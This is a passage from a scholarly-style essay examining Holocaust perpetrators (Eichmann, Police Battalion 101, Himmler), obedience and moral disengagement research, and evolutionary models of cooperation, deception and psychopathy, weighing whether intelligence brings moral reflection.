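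Luban has a good answer to critics of Arendt who point to Eichmann's initiative. Ambitious managers try to guess what the boss wants and do it before he asks, and they may sincerely call this following orders. This differs from the passive obedience that Stanley Milgram studied. Evidence that Eichmann was energetic and inventive therefore does not refute Arendt.

Luban suggests, more daringly, that there may have been no real Eichmann to describe correctly. On this reading, he was a moral chameleon who talked like a fanatic among Nazis and like a humble official in court, and perhaps half believed himself each time. Even in the Argentine interviews, he called himself a little cog.

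But Eichmann did not always match his surroundings. Sassen hoped to show that the figure of six million murdered Jews was a myth, so Eichmann could easily have pleased him by denying the killings. Instead, he boasted about them. In 1944, when many SS officers were becoming "moderate" to save themselves, Eichmann kept deporting people. His immediate superiors probably still backed him, so this is not conclusive, but it looks more like conviction than imitation.

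### What kind of reflection was missing

Arendt's claim that Eichmann had no motives beyond his career is almost certainly wrong. Her claim that he did not take his victims' point of view seriously is much better supported, and the Argentine interviews strengthen it. She went further and said he was incapable of this, but his failure to do it does not establish that.

His lies suggest that he had some of the ability, at least when his life depended on it. He told Less that he had asked to go to the front because he hoped for faster promotion, but in court he said he had wanted to escape his murderous duties. JTA's *Eichmann Regards Extermination of Jews Gravest Crime in Human History* reports that he claimed to have asked his superiors repeatedly to relieve him, and that Hausner confronted him with a statement from the Sassen interviews that he had never sought a transfer. Whichever account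 was true, he knew which motive the judges would respect, so he could work out what a decent person would have felt.

We don't know whether Eichmann would have reflected if somebody had challenged him at the time, because it seems that nobody did. Heinrich Grüber, a Protestant clergyman, had gone to him several times to ask for help for Jews. At the trial, Eichmann's lawyer asked Grüber whether he had ever told Eichmann that his conduct was immoral. Grüber said that words would have been useless. He may have been right, and the Nazis sent him to a concentration camp for trying to help deported Jews. Eichmann later offered the poor excuse that nobody, not even Grüber, had reproached him for doing his duty.

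Eichmann changed little during months of questioning in Jerusalem. He called the murder of the Jews one of the greatest crimes in history and offered to hang himself in public as a warning to antisemites, but added that repentance was for little children. Since he was on trial for his life, we can learn little from either the admission or the defiance about what he would have said in 1942.

Eichmann best illustrates the kind of failure to reflect in which a person is able to reflect but doesn't. He already had a doctrine for why his victims' suffering did not count, unlike the lender who has never thought about the borrower. His remarks about Kant suggest that he may also have known at times that he was doing wrong and carried on. Arendt's stronger claim, that he was incapable of thinking about what he was doing, has the least support.

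Eichmann is a less impressive example of strategic intelligence. If Stangneth is right, he fooled one of the most perceptive reporters at the trial, but he did not fool the judges, and prosecutors used his boasts to Sassen against him. In Budapest he also lost out to Kurt Becher, a rival SS officer who won Himmler's favour by extorting businesses from rich Jews in exchange for their escape. Becher got the promotion to colonel that Eichmann had wanted throughout the war. Testimony from a Jewish leader he had bargained with helped Becher escape prosecution at Nuremberg, and he became a prosperous merchant in Bremen.

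## Perpetrators who obeyed, conformed or believed they were right

Eichmann's deportations depended on other people, who rounded up the victims, guarded the stations and shot those who hid. In *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen estimates that more than 100,000 Germans took part in the extermination of the Jews. If one adult in a hundred is a psychopath, about 1,000 of them would have been psychopaths, perhaps somewhat more because most were men. Many units did little to select their members, so most of the killers probably had an ordinary sense of right and wrong. Researchers disagree about why it didn't stop them.

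### Milgram's shock experiments

In 1961 the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited men from around New Haven for what he said was a study of memory. Milgram (1963) explains in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* that each man had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake, each stronger than the last. The machine had 30 switches, which rose in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts and had labels running from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon he stopped answering. Of the 40 men, 26 went on to the last switch.

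In another version, the men could hear the learner demand to be let out, and 25 of 40 still went to the end. Psychiatrists had predicted that only a pathological fringe of about one person in a thousand would do so, according to Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*. Many of the men who obeyed sweated, trembled or stuttered, and some had fits of nervous laughter. Unlike an amoralist, they seem to have judged that they were doing something wrong and felt some pull to stop.

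The well-known 65% obedience rate comes from the first version of Milgram's experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (2014) combined 21 versions, with 740 participants in total, and found that 44% obeyed fully. Far fewer participants obeyed when the victim was close to them. When he sat in the same room, 40% went to the end, and when participants had to force his hand onto a metal plate, 30% did.

Later critics searched Milgram's archive. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, reported the results selectively, and benefited from the publicity around Eichmann's trial. It accepts that the situation influenced people but disputes that the experiments settle what human nature is like. Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist who listened to the recordings, found that the experimenter often pressed people well beyond his script and that many participants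 suspected a trick.

In a follow-up questionnaire, Milgram asked participants whether they had believed the shocks were painful. Of the 369 who said they had fully believed it, 139 (38%) had gone to the end. The true figure may be higher, because people who obeyed had a reason to claim afterwards that they had seen through the experiment. Even 38% is hundreds of times the rate the psychiatrists expected.

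Milgram eventually explained obedience by an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think people follow harmful instructions because they identify with the cause. Their doubts about Milgram's explanation began with a mock prison they ran for the BBC, described in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012). They randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. Unlike Philip Zimbardo in the earlier Stanford prison experiment, they took no leading role. The men did not automatically take on their assigned roles. The prisoners came to see themselves as a group, defied the guards and set up a more equal system. Some participants later grew dissatisfied with it and plotted to impose a much harsher regime.

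On this account, Milgram's participants carried on because they thought they were helping science. Responses to the experimenter's prompts give this some support. The experimenter told participants in one prompt that the experiment required them to continue, and in the last that they had no other choice. When the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of the study decades later, nobody who received the last prompt carried on, although they had already resisted the other three. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022) reports four online studies in which willingness to follow harmful instructions depended partly on how people saw the cause. Such studies are weak evidence about killing, but they suggest that some obedient people judge that what they are doing is morally right.

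### The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101

The historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, whose men had a real chance to refuse. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) draws on the postwar interrogations of 210 former members. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly from Hamburg, including dock workers, lorry drivers and salesmen. Their average age was 39, so they had grown up before the Nazis came to power, and only about a quarter belonged to the party. Unlike the RSHA's leaders, hardly any had stayed in school past 15.

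On 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, ordered his men to round up the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. He was close to tears. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. When one man stepped forward, his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others stepped forward too. By evening the battalion had shot about 1,500 people, mostly women, children and the elderly.

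Fewer than 3% of the battalion stepped forward, but more were reluctant. The men had only moments to decide in front of their comrades, and Trapp had addressed the offer to the older ones. Later that day some asked their sergeants to release them, some loitered by the trucks, and others deliberately missed. Browning estimates that 10–20% of the men refused or evaded the shooting. Those who avoided it risked insults, extra guard duty and missed promotions. A lieutenant who had refused the night before went home in November at his own request and was later promoted.

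In explaining why men shot, Browning's *Ordinary Men* puts more weight on peer pressure and careerism than on deference to authority or fear of punishment. One man who shot said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Another said he had been cowardly. A third said he had not thought about it at the time and only began to consider years later that it had been wrong. Two men who refused said they had businesses to go back to and did not need a police career.

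Goldhagen read much of the same testimony and concluded that the men killed willingly because they believed that Jews were a mortal danger to Germany. He argues that peer pressure cannot explain the killers' cruelty or why some volunteered. In the last weeks of the war, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered guards on a march from the Helmbrechts camp to stop killing Jews. The guards still killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women, but none of about 600 other prisoners. Goldhagen also says that no German ever suffered serious punishment for refusing to kill Jews.

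Browning replied that such men also killed people they had no long-standing reason to hate. In January 1943 some of the battalion's policemen were on their way to the cinema when they heard that a Pole had shot a German policeman. They went to a nearby village, killed 12 to 15 elderly Poles and returned to the cinema. The battalion also included 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. One witness said the Luxembourgers in his company took part in every action. Two of them later published memoirs that listed their acts of defiance but never mentioned Jews, and Browning infers that they had behaved like the others.

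The evidence from the Luxembourgers is suggestive at best, because it depends on one witness and two silences. But the killing of the Poles shows that German policemen could murder civilians without special hatred of Jews. Goldhagen's distrust of what the men said about themselves is better founded. German law counted racial hatred as a motive that could turn a killing into murder, so anyone under investigation had good reason not to mention it.

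Whether Browning or Goldhagen is right matters for the argument from human cases. In Browning's account, the policemen either did not think about what they were doing or acted against their own judgement, whereas in Goldhagen's they judged the killing to be right. Some men may fit both descriptions. One policeman whom Goldhagen quotes said he had believed the propaganda about Jewish guilt, and that the thought of disobeying had never entered his mind. He had apparently never examined his belief. None of these men needed much strategic intelligence, though, because their superiors did the planning.

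### How people excuse themselves

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, thought most people normally hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. He used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid this self-condemnation. The examples in the table come from *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999).

| Mechanism | What people do | Example |
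|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Treat the harm as serving a good cause | Soldiers see killing as a way to save humanity from subjugation |
| Euphemistic labelling | Give the harm an innocent name | The military calls bombing "servicing the target" |
| Advantageous comparison | Compare it with something worse | Defenders of the Vietnam War weighed its destruction against communist rule |
| Displacement of responsibility | Attribute it to an authority | Nazi camp commandants said they were carrying out orders |
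| Diffusion of responsibility | Divide the work among many people | A prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men said he wasn't the executioner |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoid finding out what happens | An arms dealer said he never wanted to know how buyers would use his weapons |
| Dehumanisation | Deny that the victims are fully human | Greek torturers called their victims "worms" |
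| Attribution of blame | Say the victims provoked it | One side in a conflict picks out an enemy's defensive act and calls it the start |

Several of these appear at Józefów. Trapp told his men to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. In later months, other units usually did the most brutal work of clearing the ghettos. The policemen told investigators that they had only been in the cordon.

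Excuses given to an investigator twenty years later do not show what someone was thinking at the time. Experiments are better evidence because researchers can introduce the excuse before the person acts. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, volunteers punished other people's poor decisions with what they thought were electric shocks. Volunteers gave stronger shocks to people the researchers had described in degrading terms than to people described as decent. They also gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with a group, and they punished especially harshly when both conditions applied.

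Bandura repeats a story from Primo Levi about a Nazi camp commandant who was asked why the guards degraded people they were about to kill anyway. He answered that it made the work easier for those who operated the gas chambers. If he was right, the staff had moral inhibitions that the degradation helped them overcome, and someone with no conscience would not have needed that help.

*Moral Disengagement*, a set of lecture notes in moral psychology, points out that reasoning probably also plays a part in most mechanisms of moral disengagement, especially justification and blame. But such reasoning does not amount to moral reflection if its purpose is to let people carry on as before. Clever people might be better at reasoning this way.

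### Himmler's decency and Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Some perpetrators believed their actions were right under their own moral code. In *The Nazi Conscience* (2003), the historian Claudia Koonz argues that the planners of genocide followed strict ethical maxims, which applied only within the "Aryan" community. They thought a people is like an organism that must struggle to survive, that each people develops its own values, and that conquerors may use force against populations in their way. Koonz finds parallels to these ideas in other countries, but she thinks there was little precedent for the Nazi idea that a state could strip assimilated citizens of legal protection because of their ancestry.

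On this view, conscience tells people what duties they have and to whom. Koonz gives the example of Alfons Heck, a member of the Hitler Youth who watched the Gestapo take away his best friend, Heinz, in 1940. Heck thought it was a misfortune that Heinz was Jewish, but did not think it was terrible to arrest Jews.

Heinrich Himmler expressed this morality most openly in a speech to SS generals at Posen, in occupied Poland, on 4 October 1943. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset*, he spoke of exterminating the Jews and praised his men for having seen a thousand corpses lying together and "still remained decent". Two days later he told regional party leaders that he had not felt justified in killing Jewish men while letting their children grow up to take revenge.

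In another part of the first speech, reproduced in *Excerpt from Himmler’s Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen (October 4, 1943)*, Himmler imagined an officer objecting that it was inhuman to make women and children dig an anti-tank ditch because the work would kill them. Himmler said he would reply that the officer was a murderer of his own blood, because German soldiers would die without the ditch.

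Himmler wanted to strengthen his generals' resolve and remind them that they were all implicated, so the speech is not a reliable guide to his private thoughts. But he evidently expected them to want to hear that they were decent.

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett takes Himmler's morality to be sincere and compares Himmler with Huck, the hero of Mark Twain's novel, who helps a slave called Jim escape. Huck has never questioned slavery, and his conscience troubles him because he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when two slave-hunters ask about the man on his raft, he says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he was too weak to do right.

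Bennett points out that all Huck's reasons favour betraying Jim. Only his sympathy, by which Bennett means fellow feeling of any kind, favours helping him. Huck followed his sympathy rather than his bad morality, and Himmler did the opposite. Bennett infers that Himmler felt some sympathy from his stomach convulsions and his remarks to his masseur, Felix Kersten, about the great burden he had to bear. This evidence is fairly weak, since Kersten's memoirs are unreliable and stomach trouble has many causes.

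A third case is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who argued that sinners deserve to suffer in hell forever. He reasoned that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. Edwards seems to have felt little sympathy for the damned, but he had clearly thought about the matter.

Bennett concludes that we should test our principles against our sympathies, though he does not think sympathy should always win. For example, he supported fighting the Second World War despite the suffering it caused. Huck never revises his principles and instead decides to stop bothering with morality. The philosopher James Montmarquet objects that Huck deserves no praise for helping Jim, because he did not believe he ought to. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this objection. Whether or not Huck deserves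 praise, his unreflective liking for Jim kept Jim safer than acting on his principles would have.

### When reflection goes wrong

Himmler and Edwards are awkward examples of people who lacked moral reflection, because both gave moral reasons for their conclusions. Himmler's reasons depended partly on falsehoods. He told the generals that if Jews were still in Germany's cities, they would be working as secret saboteurs. Someone who sincerely believed this might think at length about his duty and still decide to commit murder.

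Himmler probably did not reflect in the full sense, which requires being ready to change one's mind. He complained in the same speech that ordinary Germans could each name a Jew who was not like the others. Someone willing to revise his view would have taken these exceptions as evidence against it, but Himmler treated them as a sign of weakness. The same judgment is harder to make about every believer. If we assume that anyone who reached a monstrous conclusion cannot really have reflected, we make the same mistake as a defender of Arendt who says that wrongdoers by definition have not thought.

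Perpetrators who believed they were right weaken the current argument from human cases, because historians cannot count them all as capable people with little moral reflection. The large number of people who took part in the Holocaust does not show how common that combination is. Those who obeyed or conformed also provide limited evidence, since most of them showed no particular strategic skill.

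But the same cases make the hopeful view of intelligence harder to defend. Even if greater intelligence always led people to reflect on their aims, they could still start from bad premises, or reach the right conclusion and then give in to pressure, as many of Milgram's participants seem to have done.

A defender of the hopeful view could reply that a more intelligent agent would have fewer false beliefs. This is a good reply for factual errors, although the doctorates of the RSHA's leaders did not stop them from believing in a Jewish conspiracy. It is weaker for the anti-tank ditch, because Himmler knew that the digging could kill the women and children, and he was right that an undefended position could lead to German deaths. His error was to think that only the Germans mattered, and it is much less clear that intelligence alone would have corrected that.

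## How cooperation and manipulation evolved together

The officials who organised the Holocaust deceived their victims and cooperated closely with one another. Both required the ability to understand what other people believe and want. *Trust and Cooperation* points out that if you know what someone wants and what situation he is in, you can predict what he will do, which is useful with partners, enemies and prey.

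Many evolutionary researchers think primates became intelligent largely because they lived in groups whose members both needed and competed with one another. If these researchers are right, strategic intelligence is very old, and people's tendency to examine their own aims needs a separate explanation.

### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

In 1966 the primatologist Alison Jolly reported that wild lemurs in Madagascar had social lives much like those of monkeys, although they were far worse at solving problems with objects. She inferred that complicated societies came first and cleverness with objects developed within them.

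Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, started from a similar puzzle. Apes reason impressively in laboratories but hardly seem to need this ability in the wild. The gorillas he watched for two months had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do use tools, such as sticks they poke into termite mounds, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying one another.

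Humphrey proposed that the hard problems came from other animals. Each member of a group gains by keeping the group together, and also by "exploiting and out-manoeuvring others within it". He compared this to chess, because the other player reacts to every move. Since an animal's rivals belong to its own species, any inherited gain in cunning spreads and raises the standard for the next generation. Humphrey called this a ratchet and thought it would stop when settling social disputes took too much time away from finding food.

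Humphrey's theory included sympathy as well as selfish cunning. He thought that social animals, unlike chess players, who play only to win, partly adopt one another's goals, and that this sympathy tempers their selfishness. The theory's sinister name came later, from *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a 1988 collection edited by the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten.

In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) call deception tactical when an animal uses an ordinary act in an unusual context, so that another animal it knows misreads the act to the deceiver's advantage. They asked 115 primatologists for examples and added some of their own. In one example, a young male baboon, ME, attacked a juvenile, who screamed. Several adults ran over the hill, grunting aggressively. ME stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they spot a predator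 or another troop. The adults stopped and looked too, and did not attack him. The observers searched the valley with binoculars and found nothing.

In *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, Thomas objected to a similar case because nobody can be sure that a baboon saw nothing. It might have mistaken a rock for a predator, in which case it was not deceiving anyone. Even if ME's stare was a trick, he may have learned only that staring into the distance ends fights, which takes much less intelligence than understanding that other baboons will follow his gaze. Whiten and Byrne admit that their records do not settle this. They suggest checking whether a baboon stops staring when the others turn their backs.

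Experiments can at least rule out coincidence. Akst (2009), in *Can monkeys mislead*, reports one in which capuchin monkeys gave false predator alarms, which made senior members of the troop run away and leave more food behind. But useful deception doesn't require much brainpower. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off larger fish, sometimes cheats by biting them instead. According to *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, various kinds of animals behave more cooperatively when others are watching.

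*Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), by the Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal, is the best-known account of how closely cooperation and manipulation can be linked. In 1976 Yeroen was the dominant male in the chimpanzee colony at Arnhem Zoo. His rival Luit displaced him with help from a younger male, Nikkie, who kept Yeroen's female supporters away. Yeroen then sided with Nikkie against Luit, which made Nikkie dominant and gave Yeroen more chances to mate. The allies did not trust each other much. After Nikkie injured Yeroen's hand in a fight, Yeroen limped for nearly a week, but only when Nikkie could see him. When their alliance broke down in 1980, Luit became dominant again. A few weeks later, Yeroen and Nikkie attacked him together one night, and he died of his wounds.

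None of the three could stay on top alone, so each needed an ally and had to judge when that ally was about to change sides. An animal would have been easy to exploit if it could only cooperate, and would soon have had no allies if it could only cheat.

### Brain size, group size and deception

If social life made primates intelligent, species with more complicated societies should have larger brains. In 1992 the British psychologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates by the ratio of the size of the neocortex, a part of the brain involved in learning and memory, to that of the rest of the brain. Primates with a higher ratio lived in larger groups, but the ratio was unrelated to how much fruit they ate. The idea that large brains evolved to handle social life became known as the social brain hypothesis. It is broader than the Machiavellian version, since life in a large group may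 require keeping track of friends as much as outwitting rivals.

Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp tested the Machiavellian version more directly in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). They used field records of deception in 18 species (National Geographic, *Machiavellian Monkeys*) and adjusted for how much researchers had watched each species. Deception was more frequent in species with a larger neocortex, while group size and the size of the rest of the brain had no significant effect. In the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), Byrne explains that a successful deceiver must learn quickly about many individuals, including who is related and who has quarrelled. He expected a measure of cooperative skill to give a similar result.

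Adjusting these records for research effort cannot remove any bias in how observers interpret behavior. Whiten and Byrne themselves wondered whether chimpanzees attract scientists who are keen to find cleverness. If they do, the same act might count as deception in a chimpanzee but as an accident in a lemur.

A much larger study by DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, then challenged the idea. They compared more than 140 species. Once they had adjusted for body size and for how closely the species were related, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and none of their measures of social life predicted brain size. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien suggests two reasons why fruit-eaters have larger brains. Fruit is harder to find than leaves and often has to be taken out of its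 skin, so eating it may take more intelligence. It also supplies more energy, which a large brain needs.

DeCasien also noticed that earlier studies had contradicted one another. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another found them in species where several males and several females mate with one another. Each team took its result as support for the social brain hypothesis. If contradictory results can both count as support, neither study tested the hypothesis well.

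But DeCasien and her colleagues had measured whole brains, whereas Dunbar had measured the neocortex. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social life and cooperation were associated with the neocortex and with absolute brain size, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. Dunbar was not a neutral judge, but the difference between measures helps explain why researchers kept disagreeing.

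*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used a model that allows for the time a species takes to adapt to a new way of life. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Species tended to evolve smaller brains after switching to eating leaves and larger brains after switching to more complex social systems. Yet larger groups were associated with smaller brains, the opposite of what Dunbar's result would suggest, though the effect was tiny and came mostly from lemurs and their relatives. *Why big brains?* also found support for both the dietary and social explanations in primates, with stronger and more consistent results for diet.

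Results from other animals are also mixed. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* reports a link between social life and brain size in fish, but *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found no such link in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Social life is therefore at most one of several causes of large brains.

Brain size may also be a poor measure of intelligence. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social test, which involved taking food from a person who was not looking, but no better on a non-social one. Brain size did not predict performance on either test. This is good evidence that group life sharpens social skill in particular, though six species is a very small sample.

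The argument from human cases does not depend on how this dispute ends, because people could still use a brain that evolved for finding fruit or making tools to plan a betrayal. DeCasien suggests that our ancestors' brains may first have grown because technical invention was useful, and that people later used these larger brains for social life.

### Human cooperation

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks humans differ from other apes mainly in how well they cooperate. In his view, apes understand a good deal about what others want and see, but they rarely form "shared intentions", in which two individuals pursue a goal as "we" and each expects the other to do his part. Two people carrying a table downstairs have a shared intention. Tomasello thinks chimpanzees hunting a monkey together usually don't, because each takes the best position for himself.

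In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and their colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or choosing the larger amount, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time and the orangutans 59%. On social tests, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children were right 74% of the time and the apes only 33–36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of test.

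De Waal and others objected that the children had an unfair advantage, because members of their own species tested them. The social tests also mostly involved a helpful partner. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, chimpanzees did much better when competing. A low-ranking chimpanzee would go for food that a dominant one could not see and leave food that the dominant one could see. This is evidence against the idea that apes understand little about other minds, but it fits Tomasello's view that they use this understanding mostly to compete.

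*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes another experiment that compared the two theories. Children aged three to seven watched someone else play a game and could either copy what they had seen or use the information to win more stickers from their partner. They mostly copied, even when they lost stickers by doing so. This supports the view that human minds evolved to learn from other people. It is weaker evidence about adults, who have much more to gain from outwitting one another than children do.

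The cooperative account gives some support to Railton's idea that learning and moral sensitivity have a common root. If our ancestors became intelligent by learning from and working with people they trusted, concern for partners may have developed along with intelligence. But that concern could fail to extend beyond the group. In the mathematical model in *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015), the ability to collaborate is more likely to evolve first through conflict between groups, and only later to help people deal with nature. People who evolved this way might be loyal and generous to their own group but merciless to neighbouring groups, much like the Nazi morality Koonz describes.

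### Models of cooperation and cheating

Some researchers have used computer simulations and equations to test whether cooperation and manipulation could drive each other's evolution. In 2004 the political scientist John Orbell and his colleagues simulated agents that chose whether to play a prisoner's dilemma with one another. The agents differed in how willing they were to cooperate, and in how well they could appear cooperative and see through others. Selection for those two abilities, which make up Machiavellian intelligence, could also make the agents more willing to cooperate. Agents that can identify cheats can refuse to play with them, so honest cooperation becomes more advantageous.

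McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, asked whether cooperation could make intelligence evolve. Each of their 50 simulated players had a small neural network, a set of connected units that used both players' earnings from the last round to set the probability of cooperating in the next. Extra units allowed more calculation and a longer memory, but each one lowered the player's score. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 6 points each, two defectors earned 2 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 7 and left the other with 1. Players with higher scores had more offspring, with random mutations, and each simulation ran for 50,000 generations.

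Natural selection favoured larger networks most strongly when cooperation was starting to spread. Unlike a player that always defects, one that cooperates only with cooperators has to remember who did what. Once such players were common, players that could outwit them had an advantage. Some networks cooperated at first and then switched to defecting, and others evolved to recognise constant defectors and stop helping them.

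Greater intelligence did not reliably make the players more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated somewhat less on average. McNally and colleagues also tried the snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom wants the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In that game, larger networks made almost no difference to average cooperation. In both games, populations with larger networks varied more, from very cooperative to hardly cooperative.

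McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, added deceivers to a model of cooperation. Helping someone raises the recipient's payoff by b and lowers the helper's by c. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help others. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it, but cooperators still help them by mistake in a fraction m of encounters. Deceivers never help either, but they conceal this, which lowers their payoff by d and works with probability q. Cooperators therefore help a deceiver in a fraction q + m − qm of encounters, either because the concealment works or because they make the usual mistake.

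A single deceiver among cooperators earns b(q + m − qm) − d per round, while each cooperator earns b − c. McNally and Jackson's examples use b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and m = 0.2, so cooperators earn 1. If the trick works 80% of the time (q = 0.8), the deceiver earns 1.26 − d, and deception spreads as long as d, the payoff lost to hiding, is less than 0.26. If the trick works only half the time, the deceiver earns less than 0.9 and deception cannot spread.

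If deception always works equally well, successful deceivers eventually eliminate the cooperators they exploit. Honest defectors then replace them, because deceivers still bear the cost of hiding but have nobody left to fool. Deceivers can last only if deception works less well as it becomes more common, for example because cooperators learn to spot it. In the simplest version, q equals the share of the population who are not deceivers. With the same values of b, c and m, and a hiding cost of 0.2, the population settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. With a hiding cost of 0.4, about 9% are deceivers.

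McNally and Jackson then tested the idea on 24 primate species. They gave each species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for other animals' young. Species with more points had significantly more recorded deception, and neocortex size no longer had a significant effect. With so few species, the estimate for the neocortex was too imprecise to rule out a real effect in wild animals. McNally and Jackson warn that nearly all the records of deception are anecdotes, and call their results initial support for the theory. If they are right, lying is worthwhile only in species that cooperate a lot.

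### Mealey's theory of psychopathy

De Waal describes a female chimpanzee called Puist who sometimes held out her hand to an opponent after a fight, as chimpanzees do to make peace, and then grabbed the opponent when she took it. This trick works only because most chimpanzees who hold out a hand are sincere, and low-ranking chimpanzees had already learned to mistrust Puist. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning a strategy does worse as it becomes more common.

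Frequency dependence can keep a small number of cheats in a population indefinitely. Suppose that cooperating costs c. Cheats save this cost but pay a penalty k if someone catches them. People become more watchful as cheats become more common, so the chance of catching a cheat is s times p, where p is the cheats' share of the population and s is how quickly people become watchful. On average, then, cheating costs k × s × p. The share stops changing when this equals c, so

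p = c/(ks).

If c is 1, k is 20 and s is 1, the share of cheats settles at 5%. At 2%, cheats would lose only 0.4 on average, less than the 1 that cooperators give up, so cheating would spread. At 10%, cheats would lose 2 on average, so cheating would decline. Doubling the penalty halves their share to 2.5% but does not eliminate them, because people become less vigilant as cheats become rare.

In 1995 the American psychologist Linda Mealey used this idea to explain psychopathy, which she called sociopathy. She thought that primary sociopaths inherit a temperament with little fear, guilt or love, and that every society has a few of them because cheating works when it is rare. Secondary sociopaths have a less extreme temperament and turn to cheating when they cannot succeed by following the rules, perhaps because they grew up poor or neglected. She expected their numbers to vary from one society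 to another.

Mealey's theory would give the frequency claim a biological basis, since it predicts that a small minority of callous people will persist almost everywhere. But the equation predicts only how much cheating there will be. The 5% could mean that one person in twenty always cheats, or that everyone cheats one time in twenty, when it seems likely to work. In the second case, nobody need lack a conscience. Everyone would be more like the car dealer, who treats most people decently but will hide a faulty gearbox when he thinks he can get away with it.

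The numbers are also arbitrary. Nobody has measured what our ancestors gave up by cooperating or the penalty they faced for cheating, so the model could fit almost any share of psychopaths. In other models, cheats are the majority. In Gavrilets's model, a population that never becomes good at collaborating may split into two inherited types, a few people who contribute and many who live off them.

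Berg and colleagues point out that psychopathy seems to be a matter of degree. This is a problem for the simplest version of Mealey's theory, in which psychopaths are a separate inherited type, because we might then expect a clear gap between them and everyone else. However, frequency dependence could also maintain a range of temperaments.

Psychopathy could instead be a disorder caused by harmful mutations or problems in early development. If so, psychopathic people should tend to have other problems too, and their slightly lower IQs fit this. But in 2001 Martin Lalumière and his colleagues found that psychopathic offenders had fewer complications around birth and more symmetrical bodies than other offenders. Symmetry is usually a sign of healthy development. This is only weak evidence for Mealey, because both groups of offenders were less symmetrical than 31 men who were not offenders.

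The experiments in which callous people lied no better than others are less damaging to her theory than they may seem. Once the share of cheats stops changing, cheats do exactly as well as cooperators, so we should not expect them to be unusually successful. Their evolutionary success depends on how many surviving children they had in the past, and there is very little evidence about that.

### Groups that punish bullies

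Cheats do best among strangers, and our ancestors probably met few strangers. In 1976 the anthropologist Jane Murphy described a word, *kunlangeta*, that Yupik speakers on an island in the Bering Sea used for someone whose "mind knows what to do but he does not do it". Their example was a man who repeatedly lies and steals, and who takes advantage of women while the other men are out hunting. When Murphy asked what would have happened to such a man in earlier times, one person told her that somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody else was looking.

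The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought punishment of this kind shaped human nature. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argued that foragers keep their societies fairly equal because the weaker members act together against anyone who tries to dominate them. They start with gossip and ridicule, and may go on to expel or kill him. Boehm later surveyed 50 foraging societies and found reports of capital punishment in about half. In one case among the !Kung of southern Africa, a man called /Twi had killed several people. The community ambushed him, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

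Boehm thought that, over thousands of generations, this favoured people who could restrain themselves, and that conscience evolved as a result. Someone who feels bad about stealing is less likely to steal and be punished for it.

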